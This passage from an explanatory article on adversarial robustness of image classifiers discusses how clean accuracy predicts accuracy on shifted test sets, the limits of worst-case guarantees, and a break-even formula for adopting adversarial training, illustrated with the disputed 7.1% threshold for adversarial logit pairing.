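Failures in a fleet also come in clusters. Five of the six events in Phoenix happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. All the cars run similar software, so a road closure that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next. These 13 events therefore provide less information than 13 independent errors would, and a margin of error that assumes independence will be too narrow.

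### Which model will do better

The standard test set is a surprisingly good guide for choosing between models. Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet models without special training for robustness, measuring how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on four sets of natural photographs from other sources. The share of the variation it explained, r², was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 0.83 on a second set of video frames, whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly. Resistance to perturbations, as described earlier, hardly predicted which models would do better than this trend.

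Some models trained on much more data do better on new photographs than their clean accuracy predicts, so a hard test is useful for comparing them. CLIP and ΔCLIP, its adversarially trained counterpart, differ by less than two points on ImageNet but by more than 31 on ImageNet-A. However, ImageNet-A can't be used to rank models weaker than the one used to filter its images, because they all score close to chance.

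All these comparisons use results on one test set to predict results on another. No published study seems to rank models by accuracy on ImageNet-A, or by robust accuracy, and then check the ranking against their failures in a product. Such a study would be difficult because companies rarely deploy several models side by side and publish each one's errors.

### What limits the worst case

A search through photographs can reveal a system's failures but can't rule them out. If a tester draws 3,000 photographs at random and finds no errors, the error rate for that source is probably below 0.1%, since a higher rate would produce an error in at least 95% of such samples. That bound doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining errors.

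Perturbation research can offer a guarantee for the few networks with provable robustness. For the others, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, but it is more useful than a count of natural errors to someone facing an attacker who controls the pixels.

A guarantee against norm-bounded perturbations covers only inputs inside the norm ball. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) chose the max norm because it makes comparisons easy, but they expected realistic attackers to use changes that are hard to describe with norm balls. Stickers on stop signs are an example. A guarantee for the classifier also doesn't extend to the rest of the system. A Waymo car with a provably correct school bus detector could still have driven off too early.

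### When adversarial training pays

A developer who has both an ordinary and an adversarially trained model must choose one without knowing exactly how many attackers to expect. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers perturb. The ordinary model has clean accuracy c₀ and robust accuracy r₀, and the adversarially trained model has c₁ and r₁. Their overall accuracies are

(1 − q)c₀ + q·r₀  and  (1 − q)c₁ + q·r₁.

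Write Δclean = c₀ − c₁ for the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs, and Δrobust = r₁ − r₀ for the robust accuracy that it adds. The adversarially trained model is better when

q·Δrobust > (1 − q)·Δclean,

which rearranges to

q > Δclean / (Δclean + Δrobust).

With a clean loss of 10 points and a robust gain of 40, the threshold is 10/50 = 20%. At that share, the model loses 10 points on 80% of the inputs and gains 40 points on the other 20%, so the average change is zero.

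The threshold varies widely between real pairs of models. The next table applies the rule to figures from earlier sections. The CIFAR-10 row compares the ordinary model on RobustBench with the leading defended one.

| Pair of models | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 1.1 points | 73.7 points | 1.5% |
| CLIP and ΔCLIP on ImageNet, budget 4/255 | 1.8 points | 60.0 points | 2.9% |
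| CLIP and ΔCLIP on ImageNet-A, budget 4/255 | 31.4 points | 21.6 points | 59% |

These models also differ in size and training data, so the thresholds apply to the choice between them and don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The last two rows compare the same two models. If the ordinary inputs look like standard ImageNet pictures, ΔCLIP is the better choice once attackers supply about 3% of all inputs. That threshold rises to more than half if the ordinary inputs are as hard as those in ImageNet-A. A developer who tests only on easy pictures will therefore underestimate how much accuracy the defence loses on harder ones.

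The rule counts all errors equally. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

Δclean / (Δclean + k·Δrobust).

In the 20% example, k = 10 lowers it to 2.4%. The weighting can also go the other way. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than letting a spam message through.

The share q includes only attackers who perturb pixels within the budget as skilfully as the tester did. Weaker attackers leave the ordinary model with some accuracy, so the robust model's gain is smaller. If that gain falls from 40 points to 10 in the first example, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. Attackers who use stickers or pick out natural errors don't count towards q, and some attackers may switch to these methods once the defence is in place. Goodfellow considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume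 that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is, but nobody has measured the actual share for most products.

### The 7.1% threshold

The figure of about 7% mentioned at the start, for choosing between a defended and an undefended ImageNet classifier, is a break-even share of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues give it as 7.1%, reproduced from work by Kannan and colleagues. The defence, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to produce similar scores for a picture and its perturbed version.

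Kannan and colleagues tested the defense against targeted attacks of up to ten steps, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. The defended network kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for a form of PGD training and 0.7% for an undefended network. The defense breaks even with no defense when attackers supply 7.1% of inputs, so its 27.2-point gain under attack implies a loss of only about two points on clean inputs. In Gilmer and colleagues' plot, PGD training is never the best choice, whatever share of inputs attackers supply.

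Adversarial logit pairing slowed the search for perturbations that fool the network but did not remove them. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models that the defence's developers had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

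If the defence adds at most 0.6 points and loses two, the break-even share of attackers is at least 77%. This estimate favours the defence, because Engstrom and colleagues found that an undefended network did about as badly as the defended one at this budget. If the defence adds nothing, no share of attackers would justify it.

The developers accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so the attack doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) later examined the method in several settings and found that it may give some real robustness, especially in combination with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. The true threshold is therefore well above 7.1%, although nobody can say by how much for the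 unreleased models. Based on the figures for the released models, anyone who adopted the defence expecting attackers to supply 10% of inputs would have lost almost two points of overall accuracy on clean pictures and gained less than a tenth of a point on attacked ones.
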